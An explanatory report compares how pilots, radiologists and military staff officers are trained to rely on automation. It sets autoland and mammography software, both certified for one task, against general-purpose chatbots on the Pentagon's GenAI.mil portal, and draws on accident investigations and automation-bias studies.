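# Training people to rely on certified automation and on general-purpose language models

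## What are pilots, radiologists and staff officers each asked to rely on?

Reliance training teaches people when to act on the output of a machine that is usually right but sometimes wrong, and when to disregard that output. Airlines built such training around the autopilot over several decades. Radiologists began to need it in 1998, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. Since December 2025 a much larger group has needed it too. The US Department of Defense now offers commercial chatbots to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and some Army staffs use AI tools to help plan operations.

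Reliance means acting on a machine's output, whatever a person says about trusting it. A captain who tells colleagues the chatbot is rubbish and then copies its march times into an order has relied on it.

### Three people at work

Pilots landing an airliner in fog can use its automatic landing system. The autopilot follows radio beams from transmitters beside the runway, raises the nose to soften the touchdown and lands the aircraft. The pilots compare their instruments with one another, watch for warnings and stay ready to climb away. They rely on a machine to control a flight path for a few minutes, and everybody agrees on what a good landing is. The flight manual sets operating limits outside which the crew must not use the system, including a maximum crosswind, typically between 15 and 25 knots.

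A radiologist reading a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, relies on software for a second look. The software analyses the same image and marks each spot that resembles a cancer. In the original arrangement, she reads the image unaided, then looks at the marks and decides whether to change her assessment. The main evidence she needs to overrule the software is already on her screen.

A staff officer does the analysis, planning and drafting that a commander uses to make decisions. The officer is asked to rely on a general-purpose language model, which produces text for almost any request and which nobody built or approved for one specific task. He may upload a long order from a higher headquarters and get a fluent summary, then ask the same model an hour later for a fuel estimate or a speech.

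The staff officer uses a general-purpose language model through GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, a government version of Google's Gemini. That month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a memo to the workforce, "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The portal had recorded almost 1.7 million users by 2 July 2026 (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On 31 August the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Elon Musk's Grok (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*), so users can now put the same request to models from three suppliers.

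The September counts conflict. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told a conference on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used the portal and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. He put the number of users at the start of the second Trump administration at roughly 80,000. But according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), the Pentagon's top AI officer said the portal had more than 2 million users in a single week. A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever logged in, so one figure must be wrong or out of date. Mazol's total matches the one from July, and he may have been repeating it. On either count more than half of the workforce has tried the portal, though neither count distinguishes clerks who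 fill in travel forms from planners who draft orders.

Officials said they do not want to use the portal's models for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). That limit may be hard to keep to in planning, since the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) lists planning among the intended uses of its ChatGPT version, and Mazol said the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks.

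### What staff work consists of

Much of what staff officers do is office work. Staff at the Pentagon make charts, write papers, give briefings and coordinate between offices, much as their predecessors did in 1956, according to *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026). The 1st Armored Division's personnel section used an AI tool to find the most common problems in thousands of soldiers' pay records, which would once have taken weeks by hand, according to the U.S. Army's *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*.

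The U.S. Army plans operations using a fixed procedure called the military decision-making process. *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older Army manual, lists seven steps, and the process still has seven. A "course of action" is one possible way of carrying out the mission.

| Step | What the staff does | A product that a language model might draft |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | Reads the order from above and alerts its own units | Warning order, a short notice that lets units start preparing |
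| Mission analysis | Works out tasks, limits, assumptions and risks | List of the tasks that the order states or implies |
| Course of action development | Devises several ways to do the job | Written description of one course of action |
| Course of action analysis (wargaming) | Plays each option against the enemy's likely moves | Synchronization matrix, a table of which unit does what and when |
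| Course of action comparison | Weighs the options against set criteria | Scoring table with a short justification for each score |
| Course of action approval | Briefs the commander, who chooses | Slides for the briefing |
| Orders production | Writes out the chosen plan for the units | Operations order |

Three Army captains, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, took part when a brigade used AI tools in this process at Fort Polk, Louisiana, and described it for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The staff fed the division's order into a tool that extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines, and sent a warning order to the battalions within an hour. Later the lead planner talked through the defence at the map for about twenty minutes while a transcription tool recorded him. Half an hour after that, the staff had a first draft of the operations order in the Army's format.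 The brigade produced three full orders this way, each in about 23 hours.

The staff also used a tool to prepare for the meeting where it fits the parts of the plan together. The executive officer had the tool generate awkward questions, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through thirty minutes early. The staff did not use the tools for courses of action, which the planner, the commander and the operations officer worked out by hand.

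The captains report that the drafts contained wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (lines on the map that units use to coordinate movement), plausible names for control measures that did not exist in the original order, and travel times wrong by thirty to sixty minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors, and the captains credit training and discipline for that. This is a unit's account of its own performance, and it covers only the errors that somebody noticed. The captains don't say how many drafts or mistakes there were, so readers can't calculate an error rate or tell how many errors reached the battalions.

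A careful officer can check for all the errors on that list using the division's order, a map or a calculator. Other parts of a plan have nothing to check against. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human beings, which lack accurate models and directly observed data. It gives what the enemy will do as an example of a question no system can settle. A pilot learns within minutes whether the landing was good, and a biopsy can settle most of a radiologist's doubts. A staff officer may never find out whether the course of action he recommended was the best one, because the Army carries out only one and a sound plan can still fail.

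### How reliance goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence and using one's own judgement. For example, a driver might follow her satellite navigation onto a closed road, past a sign she could have read.

The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, as when a crew gets a false fire warning and shuts down a healthy engine without looking at the other gauges. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a radiologist passes over a faint mass because the software left that part of the image unmarked. Omission errors are easier to miss with a chatbot because it has no warning light. For example, an officer asks for every constraint in the division's order, gets a tidy list of nine, and doesn't check the order for a tenth that the chatbot left out.

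Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting correct machine advice. For example, an officer who caught the chatbot inventing a phase line on Monday might work out Tuesday's convoy timings by hand, although the chatbot had them right, and his units would lose two hours of preparation. Canter lists both surrender to the machine under stress and distrust of valid output among the risks for Pentagon staffs.

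Calibrated reliance means accepting a machine's output when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a product marks tiny calcium deposits in breast images almost every time but often misses distorted tissue. A calibrated radiologist treats an unmarked image as good evidence that there are no calcium deposits, but still searches for distorted tissue herself.

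How often someone accepts a tool's output is a poor measure of calibration. If a tool gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, two officers could each accept 90, with one rejecting exactly the ten wrong answers and the other rejecting ten right ones and acting on all ten errors. Only the first is calibrated. A course that merely makes people warier can therefore fail by leading them to reject right answers. Someone who rejects all 100 answers makes no commission errors but discards 90 right answers.

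### The four conditions

To be calibrated, a user needs some basis for judging when a particular output is likely to be wrong. Pilots and radiologists get part of that basis before they first use their machines, because the machines meet four conditions.

Certification for a stated use means that a regulator has approved a system for a particular job, based on evidence the maker submitted. Aviation authorities certify automatic landing systems this way, and the FDA clears or approves medical devices. These systems have a narrow scope. A landing system lands aircraft and mammogram software marks mammograms, so a user can usually tell when a task lies outside the system's job.

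The makers of these machines also list failure modes, the specific ways a system can go wrong, such as the loss of a radio beam during the approach. An instructor can reproduce a listed failure in a simulator session. Finally, there are published performance figures, which are error rates measured for a defined task and population. For lesion-marking software, these are usually sensitivity, the share of real cancers that the software marks, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it leaves unmarked.

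The staff officer's chatbot has a different kind of approval. The Department of War accredited its version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5. Oliverio (2026), in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*, explains that this information is sensitive but not classified, and that the level is a cloud-security standard. The tests that Nextgov describes also concern security. One defence agency builds the computing environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. An officer can learn from the accreditation which documents he may upload, but not how often the chatbot's summary will be correct.

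ChatGPT on GenAI.mil also has no single stated use to test. The list in OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* starts with summarizing policy documents and ends with "a wide variety" of research, planning, mission support and administrative work. According to Joint Base San Antonio, the portal's first tool had a reminder to double-check everything it provides. That is sensible advice, but it cannot help an officer with an hour to spare decide which sentences to check. CSET warns that flexible systems without well-defined uses can confuse operators and lead to misuse. It recommends that the military train and qualify the operators and regularly certify the units that use such systems, which would check the people and their procedures more than it would approve the model for a job.

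If the training that pilots and radiologists received depended on these four conditions, much of it may be useless to a headquarters with a chatbot. If it worked another way, for instance by letting trainees see the machine's errors first-hand, some of it could carry over. Either way, an instructor preparing staff officers now needs to know what is left to teach about a machine that has no approved task, clear boundary, list of failures or error rate.

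## How do certification, narrow scope, listed failures and published figures shape training?

Before training on automatic landing begins, engineers have documented what the system is for, how it can fail, how often each failure may happen and the strongest wind in which it has been shown to work. Airlines build their courses from those documents. Radiologists get similar but less detailed documentation.

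### From the rule to the flight manual

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States, and its rules for large airliners cover purpose as well as safety. Under 14 CFR 25.1301, revised in FAA (2024), every item of installed equipment must suit its intended function and carry a label showing its identity, function or operating limits. The maker therefore has to state what a system is for before anyone can judge whether it works. For example, an automatic landing system has to touch down within a set stretch of runway and, on some aircraft, steer along the centreline until the aircraft slows to taxiing speed.

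Under a companion rule, 14 CFR 25.1309, engineers classify failures by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it, regardless of which part broke. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The rule describes the permitted frequency in words such as "remote", and the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory circular that gives guidance on meeting the rule, provides the numbers.

| Class of failure | Effect | Permitted frequency | Rough number per flight hour |
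|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, or significantly more work for the crew | Remote | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to do its job reliably, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the pilots | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable, and never from a single failure | 1 in a billion or less |

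Flying one aircraft for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate the last figure from the failure rates of parts. If each of two independent channels fails once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation works only if the channels are independent, so the FAA tells makers to look for common causes of failure, such as a power supply that feeds both. The FAA also treats the figures as guidelines. Meeting them is some evidence of safety, but the agency may want more.

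This arithmetic doesn't suit software, because software doesn't wear out. A programming error is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever certain inputs occur. Engineers can test every state of a simple system, but the FAA accepts that this is impossible or impractical for complex ones. Makers of complex systems instead show that they developed the software with a level of rigour that matches the damage a failure could do. The usual standard is DO-178C, under which developers trace each requirement through to the code and the tests.

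Levy and Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box* that there is no recorded commercial crash due to a failure of software certified under this standard. Developers check the code against its requirements, so the claim doesn't rule out crashes caused by software that correctly carried out a bad requirement.

### What a crosswind limit means

The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, dated May 2026, gives criteria for landing in fog. When nothing has failed, the chance of touching down less than 200 feet past the start of the runway must not exceed one in a million. The same limit applies to touching down more than 2,700 feet past the start, and to landing with the outer wheels more than 70 feet from the centreline. On a runway 150 feet wide, wheels 70 feet from the centreline are five feet from the edge.

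Makers show this mostly by simulating many landings with different winds, aircraft weights, flap settings, runway slopes and radio beam quality. Test pilots then fly enough real landings to show that the simulation is accurate. The FAA wants those flights to reach the full wind values used in the simulation, typically at least 25 knots of headwind, 15 of crosswind and 10 of tailwind. Because winds that strong may not occur during testing, the agency also counts the simulation as validated if the pilots made at least four landings at 80% or more of the full value and did their best to find the full value. For a 15-knot crosswind, four landings at 12 knots could be enough.

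The crosswind number in a flight manual is the highest crosswind at which the system has been shown to meet the one-in-a-million figure. The system may still work safely at 16 knots, and the FAA requires it to be robust near the limit. But nobody has shown that the figure still holds at that speed, so a crew that relies on the system there is guessing.

A "fail-passive" landing system may stop working after a fault, but it must leave the aircraft in trim and close to its path so that the pilot can take over or climb away. A "fail-operational" system must be able to finish the landing after any single fault that occurs below a set point called the alert height. The FAA's failure calculations for such systems start at 200 feet. Above the alert height, the system must display a message if a fault has reduced it to fail-passive, but below that height it must suppress the message. Pilots have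 to learn this because the absence of the message is weaker evidence of a healthy system at 100 feet than at 800.

Crews can also judge from the figures how far to rely on the machine. In flight tests, the FAA accepts that faults or poor performance may cause a go-around (the crew breaks off the landing and climbs away) on up to 5% of approaches. A fault that would prevent both a safe landing and a safe go-around, and that the system fails to detect and announce, must have a probability of about one in a billion or less. The first limit is fifty million times the second. A crew inside the wind limit, with no alert and with instruments that agree, should let the aircraft land. A crew with an alert should follow the procedure for that alert, even if everything else looks normal.

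### From the flight manual to the simulator

Pilot training uses a list drawn from the engineers' analysis. If the safety case relies on pilots to respond to a failure, for example by disconnecting the autopilot and landing by hand, the maker must describe those actions in a form that others can use to write the flight manual's procedures and the pilots' training requirements. The maker also supplies information for the operating limits and for the "non-normal" procedures, the steps for abnormal situations.

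Training also affects certification. Some aircraft project guidance symbols in the pilot's line of sight, and the pilot follows them by hand. To certify a new system of this kind, makers typically need at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones. The FAA wants the pilots in these tests to vary in experience and to have the training that airline crews will get, but no special recent practice at handling guidance failures. The failures should come without warning. The resulting figures apply to the system when flown by pilots with that training, and may not hold for pilots without it.

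An airline needs the FAA's authorization before its crews may land in very low visibility. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018) describes a training programme the agency will accept. In ground school, pilots learn the wind limits, the effect of wind shear on the automatic systems, how far the aircraft may stray from its path, and what to do when equipment fails on board or at the airport. In the simulator, they practise landings in the lowest visibility the airline may use and go-arounds, including one so low that the wheels may touch the runway. They also practise handling failures of the engines, the aircraft's systems and the ground equipment, and landing in the strongest crosswind allowed.

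Crews need a good deal of teaching to apply even one published limit. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a 2026 article by eye specialists and Lufthansa flight-safety staff, Ong, Merle and colleagues describe the crosswind limit as a flat prohibition on automatic landing outside it. The FAA's version is more flexible. The limit applies at touchdown, so a crew that hears of a stronger crosswind during the approach may continue. Before touchdown, it must either receive a new report within the limit or determine for itself that the wind is within it. Some manuals word their limits so that crews may apply them only to the steady wind. Gusts above the limit then don't rule out a landing, though the crew should take them into account.

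An instructor can rehearse these limits and failures with a crew, knowing the right response in each run beforehand. Suppose the crosswind limit for an automatic landing is 15 knots. The instructor sets thick fog, and at 1,000 feet the tower reports a crosswind of 18 knots. At 400 feet the tower reports 13, and the crew lands. On the next run the second report never comes, so the crew must judge the wind from its own instruments or go around. On another, the instructor simulates the failure of one autopilot channel at 800 feet, and the crew has to notice the changed status display and work out whether the visibility is still good enough for the remaining equipment.

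To qualify for the thickest fog, a pilot must show at least one automatic landing to a full stop and one go-around from a very low height. The earlier checks, for the less severe category, include recognising a failure and responding to it properly. In refresher training, the FAA lets airlines cut back on the normal automatic landings that crews already make in service and spend the time on things pilots seldom see, such as the displays that announce a failure. In the European Union, pilots must spend 48 hours in the simulator every three years, according to Ong and colleagues.

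### What the label on lesion software must contain

The FDA classifies radiology software by what it does. Its guidance for manufacturers, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), distinguishes detection software, which directs the reader's attention to part of an image, from diagnostic software, which helps assess a lesion. Some products do both, and others only alert staff to urgent cases. The mammogram software of 1998 was for detection.

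Diagnostic software for possible cancers comes under 21 CFR 892.2060. The text is in eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, part of the online edition of the federal regulations. Makers must show by testing that the software improves readers' performance in the intended population. The test set must contain enough cases from important subgroups to give each its own estimate. The label must then include:

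- the patients the software is for, and the imaging equipment it works with
- the intended way of reading, for example whether the radiologist sees the software's output before or after forming her own opinion
- the software's inputs and outputs, with detailed instructions for use
- warnings and limitations, including situations in which the software may fail or do worse than expected, such as poor images or certain groups of patients
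- a detailed summary of the tests, covering the methods, the make-up of the data and the results, with separate analyses by such things as lesion type, disease stage and imaging equipment.

The section requires the label to describe the intended user and "recommended user training", but it doesn't require hospitals to provide that training, or radiologists to take it or pass a test. A radiologist who skips the training faces no consequence under this rule, whereas an airline pilot who hasn't passed the simulator check may not land in the thickest fog.

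The FDA tells makers of detection software that a reader's performance with the software may vary with her knowledge of which abnormalities it marks, the number of marks, and whether she sees them during her own reading or afterwards. If so, the improvement a maker measured with prepared readers may shrink in a clinic where nobody explained the marks.

The FDA cleared MammoScreen 2.0, made by the French company Therapixel, in November 2021 under the rule for software that both detects and diagnoses. The agency's public summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *MammoScreen 2.0*, clearly states that physicians qualified to read screening mammograms may use the software as they read, to help them find abnormalities and judge how suspicious they are on a scale from one to ten. Its only precaution is that doctors should not decide a patient's care solely on the software's analysis, which is about as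 specific as the reminder on GenAI.mil to double-check everything. The summary describes no training specific to the software, though a full label can contain much more.

The software's performance figures are hard for a radiologist to use when reading a mammogram. In tests of version 1.0 on 240 cases, radiologists' average score rose from 0.77 to 0.80 on ordinary mammograms when they had the software, and from 0.79 to 0.83 on three-dimensional ones. The score, called the "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen healthy case. With the software, readers ranked three or four more of every 100 such pairs correctly. The summary doesn't give sensitivity or specificity, so a radiologist can't work out from it how often a woman with a high rating has cancer. On the three-dimensional images, the software alone scored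 0.84, slightly above the radiologists using it, so the averages give no sign that they relied on it too much.

### What a flag is worth

A radiologist with a flagged image needs the predictive value of the flag, the share of flagged women who have cancer. It depends on sensitivity and specificity, and also on prevalence, meaning how common cancer is among the women she sees:

predictive value of a flag = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

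MammoScreen's summary lacks the inputs for this calculation, so this example uses an imaginary product with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, in a screening programme where 6 women in every 1,000 have cancer. Of 10,000 women, 60 have cancer. The software flags 54 of them and misses 6. It also flags 994 of the 9,940 healthy women. About 5% of the 1,048 flagged women therefore have cancer, and about 99.9% of the 8,952 unflagged women are healthy.

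The sensible response to a flag is to look at that spot again and call the woman back only if the second look supports it. About nineteen in twenty flagged women are healthy, so calling them all back would put 994 healthy women through further tests.

She should finish her own search even when the software flags nothing, because 6 of the 60 cancers are in unflagged images and missing one does far more harm than spending another minute reading. An unflagged result is right 99.9% of the time, but most of that accuracy comes from the rarity of cancer, since 99.4% of the women were healthy. For MammoScreen, Therapixel settles the question by stating that the software does not replace a physician's review.

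The same product deserves different treatment in a different clinic. This is how the imaginary software does as cancer becomes more common:

| Women with cancer per 1,000 | Flagged women who have cancer | Unflagged women who have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 2% | 1 in 4,500 |
| 6 | about 5% | 1 in 1,500 |
| 100 | 50% | 1 in 82 |
| 300 | about 79% | 1 in 22 |

Where 100 women in 1,000 have cancer, as might happen in a clinic for women who have found a lump, a flagged woman is as likely as not to have cancer, which justifies further tests in most cases. A missing flag is poor reassurance, since one unflagged woman in 82 has cancer, and nobody should send a woman with a lump home because of it. Radiologists who rely on the flags in the same way at both clinics will be wrong to do so in at least one of them.

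When the software's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, a flag multiplies the odds of cancer by nine, and the absence of a flag divides them by nine. To use this shortcut, a trainee has to know only roughly how common cancer is where she works. The shortcut fails if sensitivity or specificity varies between groups of patients, for example because the software does worse on dense breasts, which is a good reason for a label to report results by subgroup.

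Prevalence matters even more for purely diagnostic software. If a radiologist uses it only on lesions she has already noticed, cancer will be much more common among those lesions than among all women screened, so the lower rows of the table are the better guide.

### What an instructor can do with each condition

Certified automation has a stated use, so an instructor can call some uses wrong whatever the result. A doctor who discharges a patient based only on MammoScreen's score has misused the system, even if the patient turns out to be healthy.

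Narrow scope lets the instructor set exercises on both sides of a boundary. Aviation's boundaries are clearer than radiology's. Pilots can compare 18 knots with a 15-knot limit, but radiologists must judge what counts as "poor image quality", so a trainer would need to collect sample images from both sides of the line.

Instructors get training scenarios from the listed failures. In aviation, the list comes from an analysis of how each of the system's functions could go wrong. Similarly, the label on lesion software lists situations in which the product may perform poorly. Trainers can turn these into practice cases, though the regulation doesn't require anyone to do so.

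The published figures give instructors a target level of reliance, so they can mark a trainee down for relying too little as well as too much. Without the figures, they could only tell trainees to be careful. If a trainee is given 200 flagged images in the same proportions as the screening programme above, about 10 will show cancer. A trainee who calls back 150 of the women is following the software, and one who calls back two is probably ignoring it.

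Practice cases can also teach the wrong level of reliance. Test sets for these products usually contain far more cancers than a clinic sees, because otherwise readers would have to go through hundreds of images to find one or two. MammoScreen's 240 cases were enriched in this way. If half the cases in a practice set were cancers, the imaginary software's flags would be right 90% of the time, and a radiologist trained on that set would expect the same in the clinic, where only 5% of flags are right. Simulator sessions also include far more failures than pilots see in ordinary flying, but this does less harm because the right response to an alert on a foggy approach doesn't depend on how rare the alert is. A radiologist needs to know how often flags are right to decide how much weight to give them, so her instructor has to tell her the true rate as well as show her the cases.

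## Did training in cockpits and clinics depend on those four conditions?

There is a good case that it did. Suppose a user and a machine disagree about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a spot on an image is a cancer. The user is right 80% of the time and the machine 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The machine alone is right in 18% of all cases (0.9 × 0.2) and the user alone in 8% (0.8 × 0.1). The machine is therefore right in about 69% of their disagreements, and the user should accept its answer. If the machine is right only 70% of the time, the shares become 14% and 24%, and the user should keep their own answer. An instructor who doesn't know how accurate the machine is can't tell a trainee whose answer to use.

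An instructor without a list of failures has a similar problem, since she can't stage a breakdown that nobody has described.

That argument covers setting a standard and finding material for exercises, but it leaves open whether trainees who get both will rely on the machine well. The claim that training "depended" on the four conditions could mean that it would not have worked without them, or that they were enough to make it work. A more modest claim is that the conditions set the standard, but trainees have to acquire the habit of checking in some other way. Accidents and experiments can test whether the conditions were enough. They test less well whether the conditions were necessary, because almost every machine in the record met at least some of the four.

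### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, in clear weather, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The captain flying was new to the 777, and the captain beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* reports that the aircraft was too high, so the pilot selected an autopilot mode that he thought would bring it down faster. But he had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing, so the autopilot began to climb towards it. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Pulling them back put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed, into HOLD mode, in which it doesn't control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change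 on the display.

At 500 feet the speed was correct, but the engines were idling and the aircraft was sinking at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of the required 700 or so. Asiana's rules called for a go-around at that point, but the pilots carried on and the speed kept falling. By the time the instructor called "speed", the aircraft could no longer climb away. It was at 90 feet and 110 knots, 27 knots too slow, according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides by one of the investigators.

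The autothrottle worked as Boeing had designed it, but the pilot misunderstood it. He believed that it would start controlling speed again after he overrode it, and that in any case it would activate by itself if the aircraft got too slow. It did have this wake-up feature, but the feature didn't operate in HOLD mode. Because nothing had failed, a list of failures would not have included this event.

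The pilot may have been told about this exception. Roger Cox of the NTSB writes in AeroSafety World, the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, that a ground instructor told investigators he had warned the pilot's class about it. Other pilots of the 777 and 787 had shared the misunderstanding, according to FlightGlobal. American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the autothrottle's behaviour, according to KQED.

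The four conditions arguably didn't fully hold here, so the accident may not show that they were insufficient. The NTSB named the poor description of these systems in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training as a contributing cause. Those descriptions may help explain the pilot's beliefs, but they don't explain why three pilots failed to watch a working airspeed indicator in front of them. The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed, and the pilot flying took at least 24. William Bramble, another NTSB investigator, told the magazine that people check automated readings less as their manual work increases, and that this is "difficult to eliminate through practice and training".

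Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) concluded that the pilot would most likely have noticed the speed falling and added power if his training had included more manual flying. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to the FAA called for a demonstration of the situations in which the autothrottle gives no low-speed protection. It also called for an expert panel to identify the best ways to teach crews how automation works, which decades of experience with certified autopilots had evidently not settled. A separate *Safety Recommendation* (2014) recommended that Asiana allow more manual flight, both in training and on ordinary flights.

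### The 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX pilots were never told about the listed failures. A function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, and a single faulty sensor could set it off. That happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and all 346 people on board died. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes.

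The FAA had certified the aircraft with MCAS on board. Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major", the class for which the FAA allows up to about one failure in 100,000 flight hours. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that this rating assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the movement. Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, the part of the tail that MCAS controls, but did not simulate the faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore did not face the other problems that the real crews had to deal with at the same time, including a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

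Boeing's internal documents gave a typical pilot reaction time of about four seconds and described the result as catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA this. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, describing the system as "completely transparent to the flight crew". The FAA agreed. Its staff responsible for training requirements learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew of the redesign when he made the request.

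The rating depended on pilots responding well to a system that most of them had never heard of. This is strong evidence that a regulator's approval alone does not prepare users. It also partly supports the view that training depended on the four conditions, because airlines could not train pilots for a failure that the manual left out.

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. They noticed the automatic nose-down movement, and the captain switched off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer. He switched it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off again. The crew left it off and flew to their destination, adjusting the stabilizer by hand. They had no description of MCAS, but they had a checklist for a runaway stabilizer, which fitted the symptoms whatever the cause.

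A general procedure does not guarantee recovery either. The Ethiopian crew also discussed those switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the aircraft was already badly out of balance, the motor appears to have been on again shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### Wrong advice and expert readers

Radiologists have more independent evidence for checking a machine's advice than most users, because they can see the image themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how well this protects them from following wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that the researchers had written but presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of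 the other 40 were wrong.

The least experienced readers gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

If those percentages held across the last 40 images, the novices graded about 25 correctly and the most experienced readers about 28. Someone who copied every suggestion without looking at the images would also have graded 28 correctly. The novices did worse because they gave a wrong grade on most of the images with bad advice and rejected about a fifth of the good advice.

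Experience sometimes helped. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without it and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. But these groups are small, and a 1998 study found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) describe that result in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, along with an earlier simulator experiment on engine fires. In that experiment, 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine when an automated checklist instructed them to, although other instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine.

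In an eye-tracking study reported by AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, readers' sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to mark the cancer, and they looked at the cancer less often and for less time. So at least part of the error came before they weighed any evidence, because they had not looked long enough to have much to weigh.

These findings don't show that radiologists do badly with approved software in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of medical AI, treats simulated reading experiments as grounds for a hypothesis and gives much more weight to randomised trials. In the largest, a Swedish screening trial called MASAI with about 106,000 women, AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut reading work by 44%. Specificity was 98.5% with or without it. The software's help outweighed any automation bias among the Swedish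 readers. Dratsch's aid was wrong on 30% of the later images, and few hospitals would keep a product with that error rate. The experiment is better evidence of how radiologists respond to software errors than of how much harm those errors cause overall.

### How good figures can work against vigilance

In a 2017 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera report that automated aids of constant accuracy produce more automation bias than aids whose accuracy varies. This casts doubt on the idea that certification and published figures make users careful, because a certified machine is about as constant as a machine can be. Regulators approve a product expecting it to perform next year as it did in the tests.

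The imaginary mammogram software from the previous section shows how the habit could fade. It misses one cancer in about 1,500 unflagged images. A radiologist who reads 50 unflagged images a day meets a missed cancer about once in 30 working days, and if she overlooks it, she may not find out for a year or more. If her own search takes one minute per image, she spends 25 hours searching for every cancer the software missed. Most people would call that worthwhile, but 1,499 of those searches find nothing and feel like wasted effort. She could know the published figures by heart and still search a little less carefully each month. Users of an obviously patchy machine, by contrast, get frequent reminders to look.

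Jovchevski and colleagues point out that Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks as well as multiple ones, including cancer detection and reading heart traces. People had commonly blamed it on divided attention, as with pilots who have several jobs at once. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warns of prescribing errors. Participants followed wrong alerts and missed errors that the software had not flagged, and interruptions and harder tasks made no difference. Correct alerts greatly reduced errors. The researchers add that the remedies tried so far, including those that focus on checking, have had little success.

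A published error rate is also an average, so it can't help a reader decide whether a particular suggestion is wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work suggesting that bias increases when users aren't shown the machine's confidence for each case. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

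### Patriot and AEGIS

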